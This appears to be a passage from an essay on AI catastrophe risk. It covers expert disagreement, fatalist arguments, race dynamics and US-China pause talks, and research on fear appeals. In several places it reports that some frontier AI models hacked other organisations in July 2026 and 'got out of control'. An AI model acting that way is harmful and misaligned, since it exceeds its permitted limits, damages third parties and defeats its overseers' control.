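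### What informed people still disagree about

If ignorance were the main cause of disagreement, people who had studied the subject closely should mostly agree. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, mainly about AI that does AI research. In an intelligence explosion, such a system would design a better one, which would design a still better one, until the process no longer needed people.

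Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. They disagreed more about how hard this would be. Researchers at frontier AI companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what is worth trying, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. Some thought limits on computing power were an engineering problem, while others thought they might prevent explosive growth.

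Almost all the researchers favoured more transparency, but they disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One forecaster argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people are worried about. For example, a company could stay below a particular test score and still build something dangerous. A researcher could therefore share a campaign's fears but refuse to support its main demand.

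These 25 people are not a representative sample, since Field and colleagues looked for researchers with an interest in the subject and 157 of the 182 they invited did not take part. But the interviews suggest why informed people can remain divided. A former company researcher cited watching progress from the inside and seeing one objection after another fail. A professor said that "skepticism is like a cultural thing in academia". Some interviewees noted that believers tend to leave universities for AI companies, while sceptics pointed out that those companies have investors to impress. More arguments would not remove any of these influences, although new evidence might help. In 22 interviews, researchers discussed milestones or evidence that would change their minds, such as an AI writing 10,000 lines of entirely correct code.

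For *Why They Disagree*, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong used language models to break the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, then looked for places where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. On existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, and another 26% were about forecasts. Current facts were the subject of 19%, about half the share one would expect from how often the speakers relied on them. Only 11% were about values.

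For example, more reading would not settle Yann LeCun's disagreement with Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is below 1%, while Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has put it at 99%. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, with many well-behaved systems protecting people from a few bad ones. Yampolskiy replies that a self-modifying system would have to remain free of serious errors indefinitely, because an error that caused extinction could not be corrected.

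Podcast guests are more practised at arguing than most engineers, and language models did most of the sorting. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check how the models classified the disagreements. Koçak and colleagues also describe an earlier project in which opposing experts worked through their differences together for months. Their disagreements also centred on causes and forecasts, and their views converged little. People who know more can even be more divided, as Dan Kahan and colleagues found for science literacy and views on climate change.

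### Closeness and certainty

Trusting whoever works most closely with a technology is too simple a way to settle such disputes, if MacKenzie (1998) is right. He argued in *The Certainty Trough* that the people who build a technology are often quite uncertain about it because they have seen its shortcuts and failures. In his account, uncertainty is lower among those one step away, who use or promote the technology and rely on its makers' assurances. It rises again among outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the people in the middle form a trough.

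One reason for the trough may be that makers keep their doubts to themselves. *Wrong, but Useful*, a study of infectious disease modelling, quotes modellers who knew how uncertain their work was but feared that policymakers would ignore them if they admitted it. One called it "very dangerous to say you don't believe this model before you start". Policymakers who hear only the confident version will trust the model more than its builders do.

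If AI follows the same pattern, Hanneke, the fictional compiler engineer who sees AI as a tool that people can switch off, might be in the trough. She knows enough about software to find killer-robot films silly, but she has never watched a training run produce behaviour nobody wanted. Her confidence could then come as much from her lack of experience with training AI as from her expertise. Field's survey supports this only slightly. Industry respondents were a little more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but there were few of them, and some may have worked on frontier models themselves.

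The interviews by Field and colleagues seem to be evidence against a trough in AI, since company researchers were more confident than academics that AI would soon automate AI research. But an engineer at a frontier AI company may be very confident that the technology will become powerful and have very little confidence that anyone can control it. To test for a trough, researchers would have to ask about these two kinds of confidence separately and record how closely each person works with the most capable models.

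Even then, the people closest to AI would not necessarily be the best judges of it. Lahsen (2005), in *Seductive Simulations?*, observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them. The modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting the flaws in their own models, and it was often hard to tell makers from users. That distinction is also hard to draw in AI, where an engineer who adapts another company's model is both. An outside tester who spends every day trying to make a model misbehave may know its failures better than the people who trained it. Letting engineers like Hanneke do that work for a week, then asking for their views again six months later, would be a better test of whether knowledge changes minds than a five-minute reading.

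## If catastrophe or superhuman AI seems inevitable, is there still reason to act?

People who see no point in acting on AI risk tend to give one of four reasons: disaster is certain, AGI is certain though disaster may not be, their own effort changes nothing, or someone else will build dangerous AI if they refuse to. People switch between these beliefs in conversation, but each can be true while the others are false.

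Joaquín, the fictional founder who thinks nothing he does will change the odds, puts the chance of disaster at about one in two, so he is fatalistic about his own influence but doesn't think disaster is certain. A researcher who is certain of AGI may not be a fatalist. In the UCL survey, the 51% who called AGI inevitable were also the most eager for AI to be developed quickly. If AGI is coming whatever anyone does, making it safe matters more, just as a town that can't move away from its river has more need of a flood wall.

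*Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026) criticises technological determinism, the idea that technology arrives and society then adapts to it, for making change "seem inevitable when it is actually a choice". Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, is writing about chatbots and workplace software, but people would also have to choose to fund and build AGI. This won't comfort Joaquín much, because his own choices may make no noticeable difference even if the outcome depends entirely on human choices. In a survey by Devlin's institute, 70% of respondents felt they would find it difficult or impossible to avoid AI.

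### The idle argument

In *On Fate*, Cicero records what the Greeks called the idle argument. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, a doctor can't save you. One or the other is already settled, so there is no point in calling a doctor. The modern version is that there is no point in doing alignment research because the outcome of AI is already settled.

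The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus argued that fate may settle a patient's recovery and the doctor's visit together. An oracle can foretell that Laius will father Oedipus, but not that he will do so whether or not he sleeps with a woman.

Suppose it is already true that a program will ship on Friday. It doesn't follow that the program would still ship if all the engineers went home now, because it will ship only if they finish it. The idle argument fails because "this will happen" doesn't mean "this would happen whatever anyone did".

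Some things would happen whatever anyone did, such as the impact of an asteroid too large to deflect. Finding out whether an AI catastrophe is more like the asteroid or the software release requires studying its causes. The idle argument can't help with that, because the same reasoning would imply that there is no point in looking before you cross the road.

### How much a small push is worth

Let p be the probability that humanity survives advanced AI, and let x be the total effort that goes into making it survive. Suppose that p is a logistic function of x:

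p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This gives an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat when survival is very unlikely or almost certain, and steepest when the odds are even. Its slope is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of survival, so a person who adds a small amount of effort, d, raises that chance by about d × p × (1 − p).

If d = 0.0000001, ten million people each pushing that hard would increase x by 1, which would raise an even chance of survival to about 73%. The table shows the effect of one such push in a world of 8 billion people.

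| Chance of survival | Chance that the push makes the difference | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 95% | 1 in 210 million | 38 |
| 90% | 1 in 110 million | 72 |
| 50% | 1 in 40 million | 200 |
| 10% | 1 in 110 million | 72 |
| 1% | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |

The table is symmetrical, so an engineer who is 99% sure that everything will be fine has as weak a reason to help as a colleague who is 99% sure that everyone will die. The median respondent in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, who saw a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, could expect to save about 38 lives. Joaquín, who sees even odds, could expect to save about five times as many. A pessimist's expected gain would fall below one life only if they put the chance of survival below about 1 in 800.

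### Weak points in the calculation

The value of d is invented, and Joaquín would say that his own d is zero. He could consistently say this and still put survival at 50%, because he might think alignment is either so easy that companies will manage it without help or so hard that nobody will manage it, without knowing which. Effort wouldn't change the outcome in either case. So the calculation is a good reply to "we are probably doomed, so why bother?" but not to "nothing I do makes any difference". Still, Joaquín shouldn't be certain that effort is useless. If he allows a one-in-ten chance that the problem is of middling difficulty, where the curve holds and the odds are even, his expected gain is 20 lives.

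The value of d may also be negative. An engineer who joins a frontier AI company to make its models safer might mostly speed the company up. If she thinks she has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, her expected gain at even odds falls from 200 lives to 40. If she can't tell which is more likely, it falls to zero. She then has good reason to look for another way to help, or to wait until she knows more.

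Some efforts achieve nothing until they reach a threshold. For example, a petition might win a parliamentary hearing with 10,000 signatures but be ignored with 9,999. If an engineer thinks every final count up to 20,000 is equally likely, she has a 1 in 20,000 chance of providing the deciding signature. On average, her signature is therefore worth 1/20,000 of the value of the hearing. But if she knows that only about 200 people will sign, fatalism about that petition is correct.

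The figure of 200 lives is also an average, since the push has a 1 in 40 million chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Philosophers disagree about whether chances this small should guide decisions. If they always should, a stranger could get you to hand over your wallet by promising a large enough reward, however unlikely he was to pay. But if a million engineers each ignored a 1 in 40 million chance, together they would give up 2.5 percentage points of humanity's chance of survival. I don't think either side has won this argument, and Femi, who raises money for malaria nets and can be fairly confident that they save children, isn't making a mathematical error.

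### "Death with Dignity"

The gain shrinks towards zero as survival becomes less likely, which is hard on very pessimistic people who still want to help. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to cope in a post known as "Death with Dignity". He thought humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment, so "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". He therefore suggested aiming for "dignity", which he measured by the log-odds of survival, log(p / (1 − p)). This is the same as x in the calculation above, apart from the choice of unit.

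On this scale, doubling the odds of survival always earns one point, whether that raises the probability from 1% to about 2%, from 50% to about 67%, or from 99% to about 99.5%. Someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless can therefore still see that one project is better than another, even if both leave the chance of survival close to zero.

Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post does not recommend giving up, despite its title. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a summary by a sympathetic reader, explains that people who think nothing they can do has a decent chance of working often do nothing, when they should do whatever has the best chance. They could try to change their psychology, but this is hard. They could persuade themselves that success is likely, but one false belief tends to produce others. Yudkowsky's solution was to change the goal from surviving to improving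 the odds of survival.

According to the summary, a new goal can also lead to different decisions. Suppose the chance of survival is 1% and a scheme is equally likely to triple the odds or cut them to a quarter. On average, it would raise the chance of survival to about 1.6% but lower the log-odds. Someone trying to save the most lives would accept the gamble, but someone trying to maximize dignity, which is measured in log-odds, would refuse it. This may not have troubled Yudkowsky, who distrusted desperate schemes. The log-odds scale is also a poor way to choose between causes, because a point gained when the chance of survival is 50% raises that chance about 17 times as much as a point gained at 1%.

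Most of the dispute was about motivation. Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted the strategy but found the phrase depressing because it usually describes terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. He preferred "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player works out which unlikely draws could still win and plays for those. In the comments, Ladish added that a leading alignment researcher had told him they lost motivation because Yudkowsky constantly said that every plan would fail.

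His alternative drew objections too. A Magic player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows which plans could save humanity, so people might stake everything on a useless or dangerous plan. One commenter imagined 100 people each playing to their own outs and getting in each other's way. Another defended Yudkowsky's wording, arguing that people may find it easier to tell which of two plans is more dignified than which is less likely to end in death.

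All of this comes from the reactions of a few readers and one unnamed researcher, so it can't show which phrase works better for most people. Ladish was confident only that the dignity framing was bad for him.

### Treating limited pressures as unlimited

Pessimists often support their estimates by pointing to the money and ambition behind AI. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force greater than zero as unlimited. In her view, they count a temporary delay as no delay, call a law worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project, and assume that no penalty could outweigh the money to be made from AI. She calls this a "weak guess" that may well be unfair. Still, a two-year delay could matter a great deal if alignment research needs three more years and would otherwise get one.

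Grace also gives examples of valuable technologies that people have held back. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone has tried to clone humans or edit their genes, even though doing so might give a country an advantage and countries never explicitly agreed to abstain. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Technologies can also be delayed without anyone trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

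These examples show that large benefits don't guarantee rapid progress, but AI is harder to restrain. A country that declines to clone people gives up little that it can measure, while AI already earns money and governments want it for defence. Some of the restraint was also harmful, as the vaccine ban probably was.

More direct evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models after some of their models hacked other organisations, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank in Washington. Both companies largely resumed training once they had strengthened their safeguards. The US government also kept two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. Such short pauses wouldn't solve alignment, but they show that commercial pressure has limits.

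### The race as a game

The belief that someone else will build dangerous AI if we don't is a claim about a race, which Grace models as a two-player game. A player who builds AI loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. If there is no danger of catastrophe, each player does better by building, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built than if both did.

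Grace then adds the danger. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose ten units and nobody wins anything. Her rules give these average payoffs, with yours first:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| You hold back | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

If your rival builds, you lose six units by building and ten by holding back, so building is better. If your rival holds back, you lose one unit by building and nothing by holding back, so holding back is better. Your best move is to copy your rival, so your choice depends on what you expect your rival to do.

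With these payoffs, you do better by building if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and by not building if it is above 90%, whatever your rival does. Grace points out that her numbers are made up and that extinction is far worse than losing ten times the cost of the research. If a catastrophe means losing 100 units and everything else stays the same, building while your rival holds back stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes about 8%.

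So "others will do it anyway" can be a sound reason to build, but only if the others will build regardless of what you do and disaster is not close to certain. The table also gives the same risk for one builder as for two. But a second competitor may push the first to skip safety tests, which would make building look worse than the table suggests.

The chance of disaster also affects what an agreement needs in order to hold. At 50%, neither player gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so each needs only confidence that the other will keep it. At 5%, with Grace's original payoffs, a player who cheats gains eight units. A promise is then worth little unless inspectors would probably catch the cheating and the expected penalty is greater than eight. So two governments that disagree about the danger may also disagree about whether they need inspectors.

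Racing isn't always the best response to a rival who races. In a more detailed model, Grace lets each side divide its effort between speed and safety. In one example, an unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and your safety research helps the rival half as much as it helps you. Your best choice in the model is to put all your effort into safety and let the rival win, because making the likely winner's AI safer is worth more than a better chance of winning with an unsafe one. The result depends heavily on the numbers and on the rival using your research. The Center for American Progress uses similar reasoning when it suggests that the US might benefit from publishing its research on alignment and control even if China published nothing in return.

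### The claim that China won't pause

On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause in AI development. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, in remarks quoted by Axios. He added that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead on AI.

Bessent is describing the column of Grace's table where the rival builds. If he is right about China, and disaster is not nearly certain, his conclusion follows. But his argument does not cover the case where China would stop too. A Chinese official could make the same argument about the US, and if each government acts on its prediction, both predictions will come true. Grace pointed out in 2022 that if only China is keeping the US from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

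The Center for American Progress replied to Bessent along these lines before a planned meeting of US and Chinese officials. It argued that his remark assumed China would not cooperate, so the US position might change if China did, though it admitted that it might not. It also argued that the two countries don't need to trust each other if both can see the danger. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. Beijing may be especially worried about an American company releasing a model in a hurry. The think tank proposed five steps, including an emergency channel, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" and a regular working group on pacing AI development.

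Its evidence about Chinese intentions is thin. It relies partly on a speech in which Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control, and partly on a post in which China's state broadcaster also attacked Anthropic and demanded that the US investigate its own companies first. The headline of TechRadar's 14 September article *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* said that China had called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", which supports Bessent's view.

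Even if two governments were willing to pause, each would have to check that the other had stopped. Anthropic argued in June that a real pause would require companies in several countries, above all the US and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify (CNA, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought this could be even harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a dangerous model or running a chatbot.

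In late September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But the arrangement included no commitment to slow down (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). So China will at least talk about the danger, but it is still unknown whether it would pause if the US did.

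### When someone else would take the job

Individual engineers can make the same argument on a smaller scale. Wen, the fictional engineer who is frightened by his own work on training runs, might say that if he resigned, his company would replace him within weeks. His resignation would do almost nothing to reduce AI risk if the replacement were just as good, arrived before the delay mattered, and nobody else changed course because he had left. He might still have other reasons to go. If the replacement were slightly worse or late, his leaving would have a small effect, and the earlier calculation shows that small effects can still matter.

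Even if Wen is right about his job, it follows only that leaving would achieve little. He could still test models for dangerous behaviour or speak up in meetings, and far fewer people are ready to do that work in his place.

The argument is also much weaker for a group. A company can replace one engineer, but it would struggle to replace 300 of its best researchers in the same month. Each of the 300 may be staying because the others are, like two players in Grace's game who both build because each expects the other to. A conditional promise, such as "I will stop if 200 of my colleagues do", would let them find out how many agree without anyone having to stop first.

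A single resignation can still influence people outside the team. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left because he did not want to contribute to a race with OpenAI. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to TechRadar, several AI chief executives began calling for a slowdown after a leading Anthropic researcher resigned. They had other reasons to speak up, including the hacking incidents in July, so nobody can say how much one departure contributed. But judging Coxon's decision only by how quickly Anthropic could replace him would leave out any effect it had on the executives.

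## When do warnings move people to act, and when do they make them give up?

An engineer who reads that Evan Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% may look for a way to help, or may close the page and think about something else. Psychologists have studied such reactions for decades, mostly using warnings about smoking, disease and, more recently, climate change. Frightening messages usually persuade people a little, and tend to work better when they include something useful to do. There is much less evidence that such messages get people to do anything difficult.

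### Judging the threat, then the response

Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, explains how the same warning can have opposite effects. As *Assessment of Local Public Health Workers' Willingness to Respond to Pandemic Influenza* describes the model, people first judge how bad a threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect them (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or improbable, they reject the message without considering its advice.

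If the threat seems real, people ask whether they could carry out the recommended response (self-efficacy) and whether it would work (response efficacy). When both answers are yes, they accept the message and deal with the danger. When either answer is no, they deal with their fear instead, by denying the danger or avoiding the subject, a reaction Witte called fear control.

Imagine an engineer who maintains a train-booking system and reads an article arguing that AI may kill everyone. If the argument convinces her, she believes that she and her daughter could die along with everyone else. She scrolls to the end to find out what she should do, but the writer only urges readers to take the risk seriously. Without a specific action to consider, she can't judge whether she could do it or whether it would work. The model predicts that she will decide the writer is a crank, or joke about robot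 overlords, and skip the next article.

Now suppose the article ends by asking for volunteers to write tests that catch dangerous behaviour in AI models. She writes software tests for a living, so she can probably do it. It is harder to judge whether the tests would help, because they reduce the danger only if somebody acts on the results. If she suspects that companies would release models that fail the tests, the theory predicts she will go back to managing her fear, even though she has the right skills.

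Two of the fictional engineers from earlier would stop at different steps. Hanneke thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, so offering her a task would achieve little. Joaquín accepts the danger but thinks nothing he does will change the odds. A more frightening essay would scare him more without changing that belief.

Turning away from a warning can be sensible, although Witte's model treats denial and avoidance as bad outcomes. If the booking engineer really can't do anything, she may as well spend the evening with her daughter. A researcher could tell fear control from a sober judgement by asking her to estimate the danger before and after being offered a task she considers useful. Her estimate might rise if she had been playing down the danger to cope with it, but should stay about the same if she had calmly concluded that she couldn't help.

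### Experiments on frightening messages

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest test of these ideas, combining 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one, a neutral one or none at all, and then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended, which is modest but clearly above zero. If responses follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message would be further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group. Two features of the message were associated with larger effects.

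| What the message contained | Samples | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that people can act or that acting works | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| No such statement | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| A recommendation to do something once | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| A recommendation to do something repeatedly | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had a positive effect on average, even without an efficacy statement. They found no kind of message, action or audience for which frightening messages reliably did harm. Their results don't support some theorists' prediction that fear without efficacy would leave people less willing to act than if they had heard nothing.

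Results varied widely around these averages, however. Single samples ranged from −1.57 to 3.01, and many were small. Even within one experiment, the average effect could be positive although some people gave up. If a warning leads 30 readers out of 100 to do more and 10 to do less, its overall effect is positive, but those 10 may be the people a campaign most needs.

The comparison between messages with and without efficacy statements is also weaker evidence than the experiments themselves, because the two sets of messages may have differed in other ways. Experiments that vary efficacy directly avoid this problem. In one by Chu (1966), the effect of a frightening message on behaviour rose from 0.36 at low efficacy to 0.52 at medium and 1.71 at high, with more than 230 people at each level. But in an experiment on exercise by Wurtele and Maddux (1987), fear had its largest effect when the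 message contained no efficacy statement. That experiment had only 40 people in each comparison, so chance could easily explain the result.

In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, though the estimate was imprecise. This gives a writer little reason to add a vivid description of human extinction to an essay that has already alarmed its readers.

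Albarracín, one of the researchers, advised against relying on fear alone. She said in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) that training people in the skills they need would probably work better in most situations. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute in which Kok and colleagues argue that fear-based messages provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases.

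Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found larger effects on attitudes than on intentions to get vaccinated. Only one study measured behaviour. In that study, adding fear to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine. Similarly, a frightening essay could make an engineer more worried about AI without changing what they do.

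The people in these experiments were also unlike most AI engineers. Their average age was about 23, and the average sample was 66% female. Effects were larger in samples with more women, by about 0.03 for every ten percentage points. If that pattern held among engineers, a team that was 20% women would show an average effect of about 0.15, half the overall figure. This is a rough extrapolation, since the studies weren't designed to explain the difference.

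A more important reason to doubt that the finding on backfire applies to AI is that most of the experiments were about health, where people often know what to do before they read the message. For example, readers of a frightening leaflet about tooth decay already know to brush their teeth, even if the leaflet never mentions it. An engineer who reads about human extinction may not know of anything comparable she can do, so the 154 samples without efficacy statements don't show how she would react.

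### Fatalism and doubt about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison, because one person's effort makes little difference to the outcome and many people doubt that governments will cooperate. *Unstoppable climate change?* (Mayer and Smith, 2019) used two international surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address it. Those who believed it was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour or to be willing to pay, and this belief also affected how strongly seeing danger was linked to action.

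This fits Witte's model well, but surveys can't show whether the fatalism or the inaction came first. Believing climate change is unstoppable may stop people from acting, but someone who doesn't want to give up flying may also find the belief convenient. Mayer and Smith recommend describing climate change as difficult but solvable, which would help in the first case and do much less in the second.

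Pessimism doesn't always go with inaction. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes an American study, co-written by the social psychologist Brittany Bloodhart, that distinguished two kinds of doubt. Constructive doubt is the worry that people won't do enough, for example because most are unwilling to change. Fatalistic doubt is the belief that humans can't affect the climate at all, because "you can't fight Mother Nature". The study also distinguished constructive hope, such as the hope people get from seeing others act, from the false hope that the problem will solve itself.

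Constructive hope and constructive doubt were associated with more support for climate policies and more willingness to sign petitions or contact officials. False hope and fatalistic doubt were associated with less of both. Bloodhart cautioned that the study measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

Many engineers who sound fatalistic about AI may therefore have constructive doubts. An engineer who says "The companies are too greedy to slow down" is complaining about what people are choosing to do, and might gladly support a law that forced the companies to slow down. Saying "Nothing anyone does will matter," by contrast, is fatalistic. Many of Gates's interviewees also showed something like false hope about AI, assuming that someone else would deal with the danger.

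True fatalists may also be rarer than they seem. In *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, Ross reports a survey of 1,431 Canadians from August and September 2025. Only 11–12% thought climate action no longer mattered, but on average people guessed that 42% of Canadians thought so. Among users of the social network Bluesky, up to 37% called themselves doomers. An engineer who judges her profession by what she reads online could likewise overestimate how many of her peers are fatalistic about AI.

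### A gloomy message in 63 countries

Surveys leave cause and effect unclear, so Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues ran an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024). They randomly assigned participants to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a comparison group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One message described the effects of climate change in what the researchers called a "doom and gloom" style. Another gave examples of people solving problems together, such as restoring the ozone layer.

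The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a fact about climate change on social media. Finally, participants could get real trees planted by doing a tedious task, which was to search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page added one tree, up to eight, and participants could stop whenever they liked.

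The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other message. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the comparison group. The message also lowered support for climate policies among people who already had doubts about climate change. In an article for Scientific American, members of the team concluded that doom and gloom can encourage people to share information but also discourage them from acting.

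Helplessness is one explanation for the drop in tree planting. Planting a few trees may seem pointless to someone who has just read about a global disaster. But the messages that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest to complete. Participants had expected the study to take about 15 minutes, so some may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, and five other messages appeared to increase planting. The adjustment was exploratory, so it can't establish how much of the drop was due to helplessness rather than impatience.

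The hopeful message, about successful collective action, did not increase tree planting in the main analysis, and neither did any of the other 10 messages. It did strengthen policy support, especially among people who already believed in climate change to some extent. Reading that other people once saved the ozone layer may make a law seem worthwhile without making readers more willing to search through numbers to get trees planted.

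Making people care more may not be enough to make them act. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from the future. Some letters were written as if by the parent's own child. The letters increased parents' concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity.

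*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) reported more encouraging results from a test of 17 strategies on 7,624 American adults. Some strategies targeted response efficacy directly, for example with a quiz on how much various actions reduce emissions. Others had people imagine a good or bad future, or plan the steps towards a personal goal. The team found that some strategies encouraged both sharing and action without backfiring. However, they mainly measured action by what people intended to do, and the number-searching task suggests that getting people to do hard work is a stricter test.

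### Does talk of doom help delay?

"Discourses of climate delay" (Lamb et al., 2020) describes four kinds of argument that people who accept climate change use to justify doing little about it. The first three pass responsibility to others, favour solutions that change very little, or dwell on the downsides of acting. The fourth, "surrender", includes the claim that society could never make the necessary changes and the claim that disaster is already certain, so any action would come too late.

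ScheerPost's *The Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn't Denial, It's Delay* (2026) suggests that arguments for delay may now shape everyday attitudes to climate policy more than outright denial does. In the research it describes, many people accepted climate change but were sceptical of policies to address it. In discussions of AI, "China won't pause" resembles the first kind of surrender, and "superintelligence is coming and we will all die" resembles the second.

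The climate scientist Michael Mann has made the best-known case against talk of doom. He wrote in 2021 that it "arguably poses a greater threat to climate action than outright denial". He argued that people who believe nothing can prevent catastrophic warming have no reason to try, so they can end up doing as little as people who think climate change is a hoax. *I have no future*, an article on how to counter doomism, adds that despair harms mental health and that the science doesn't support the belief that it is too late.

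People who defend alarm can reply that a danger can be terrible without being unavoidable. *Hope, Fear and the Extinction Rebellion* (Ettinger, 2019) describes a campaign that decorated its website with skulls and hourglasses and wrote more about the effects of climate change than about solutions. Extinction Rebellion had also blocked five London bridges, so even if the website seemed to offer fear without efficacy, frightened readers could see people like themselves doing something and could join them. Bloodhart's study also supports the defenders, since constructive doubt was associated with more willingness to act.

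The experiment in 63 countries doesn't settle this dispute, because its gloomy message described how bad climate change is, and telling people that it is too late to act could have a different effect. In July 2025, the environmentalist David Suzuki did tell people that the fight against climate change was lost. In Ross's survey, about 18% of Canadians recalled the headline, and 54% of those had discussed it with people in their community. They most often reacted with frustration, helplessness and anxiety, but the survey couldn't show whether they then did less about the climate. *Climate Doom and Policy Support* (Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren, 2025) registers an American experiment that may help to answer that question, but the experiment is due to run until January 2027.

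Mann is probably right that people who believe it is too late tend to do less, but there is little evidence so far that alarm generally produces that belief. The distinction matters for AI because the same people often express both alarm and the belief that it is too late. A reader who stopped reading Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post before its call to keep working would have seen only the claim that the situation was hopeless.

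### What carries over to AI

The advice to give frightened people something to do probably applies to AI too, but it is harder to follow there because nobody can calculate how much an evening of alignment research reduces the chance of extinction. Scientists can at least estimate how much carbon a person saves by taking one fewer flight, though Sinclair and colleagues note that people still tend to overrate minor actions, such as recycling, compared with flying less.

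Progress is also harder to see in AI safety than in climate work. A climate campaigner can point to falling solar prices or a closed coal plant. An alignment researcher can show that a model misbehaves less often in a test, but the model may behave differently outside it. One of the most reassuring messages about the climate is that preventing any amount of warming reduces the harm. The same is true of AI disasters that vary in size, such as cyberattacks, but not of human extinction, so an engineer who fears extinction won't take much comfort from partial success.

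The two audiences also start from different beliefs. In the 63-country experiment, the average belief in climate change was about 86 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the gloomy message reduced policy support mainly among people who scored below about 65. AI researchers are much more divided about catastrophe. If they react the same way, a frightening message could put off the people it was meant to persuade. People can see the damage from heatwaves and floods, which may make a gloomy climate message easier to believe. The hacking incidents of July 2026 gave engineers a real example of AI systems getting out of control, but those incidents were far less severe than extinction.

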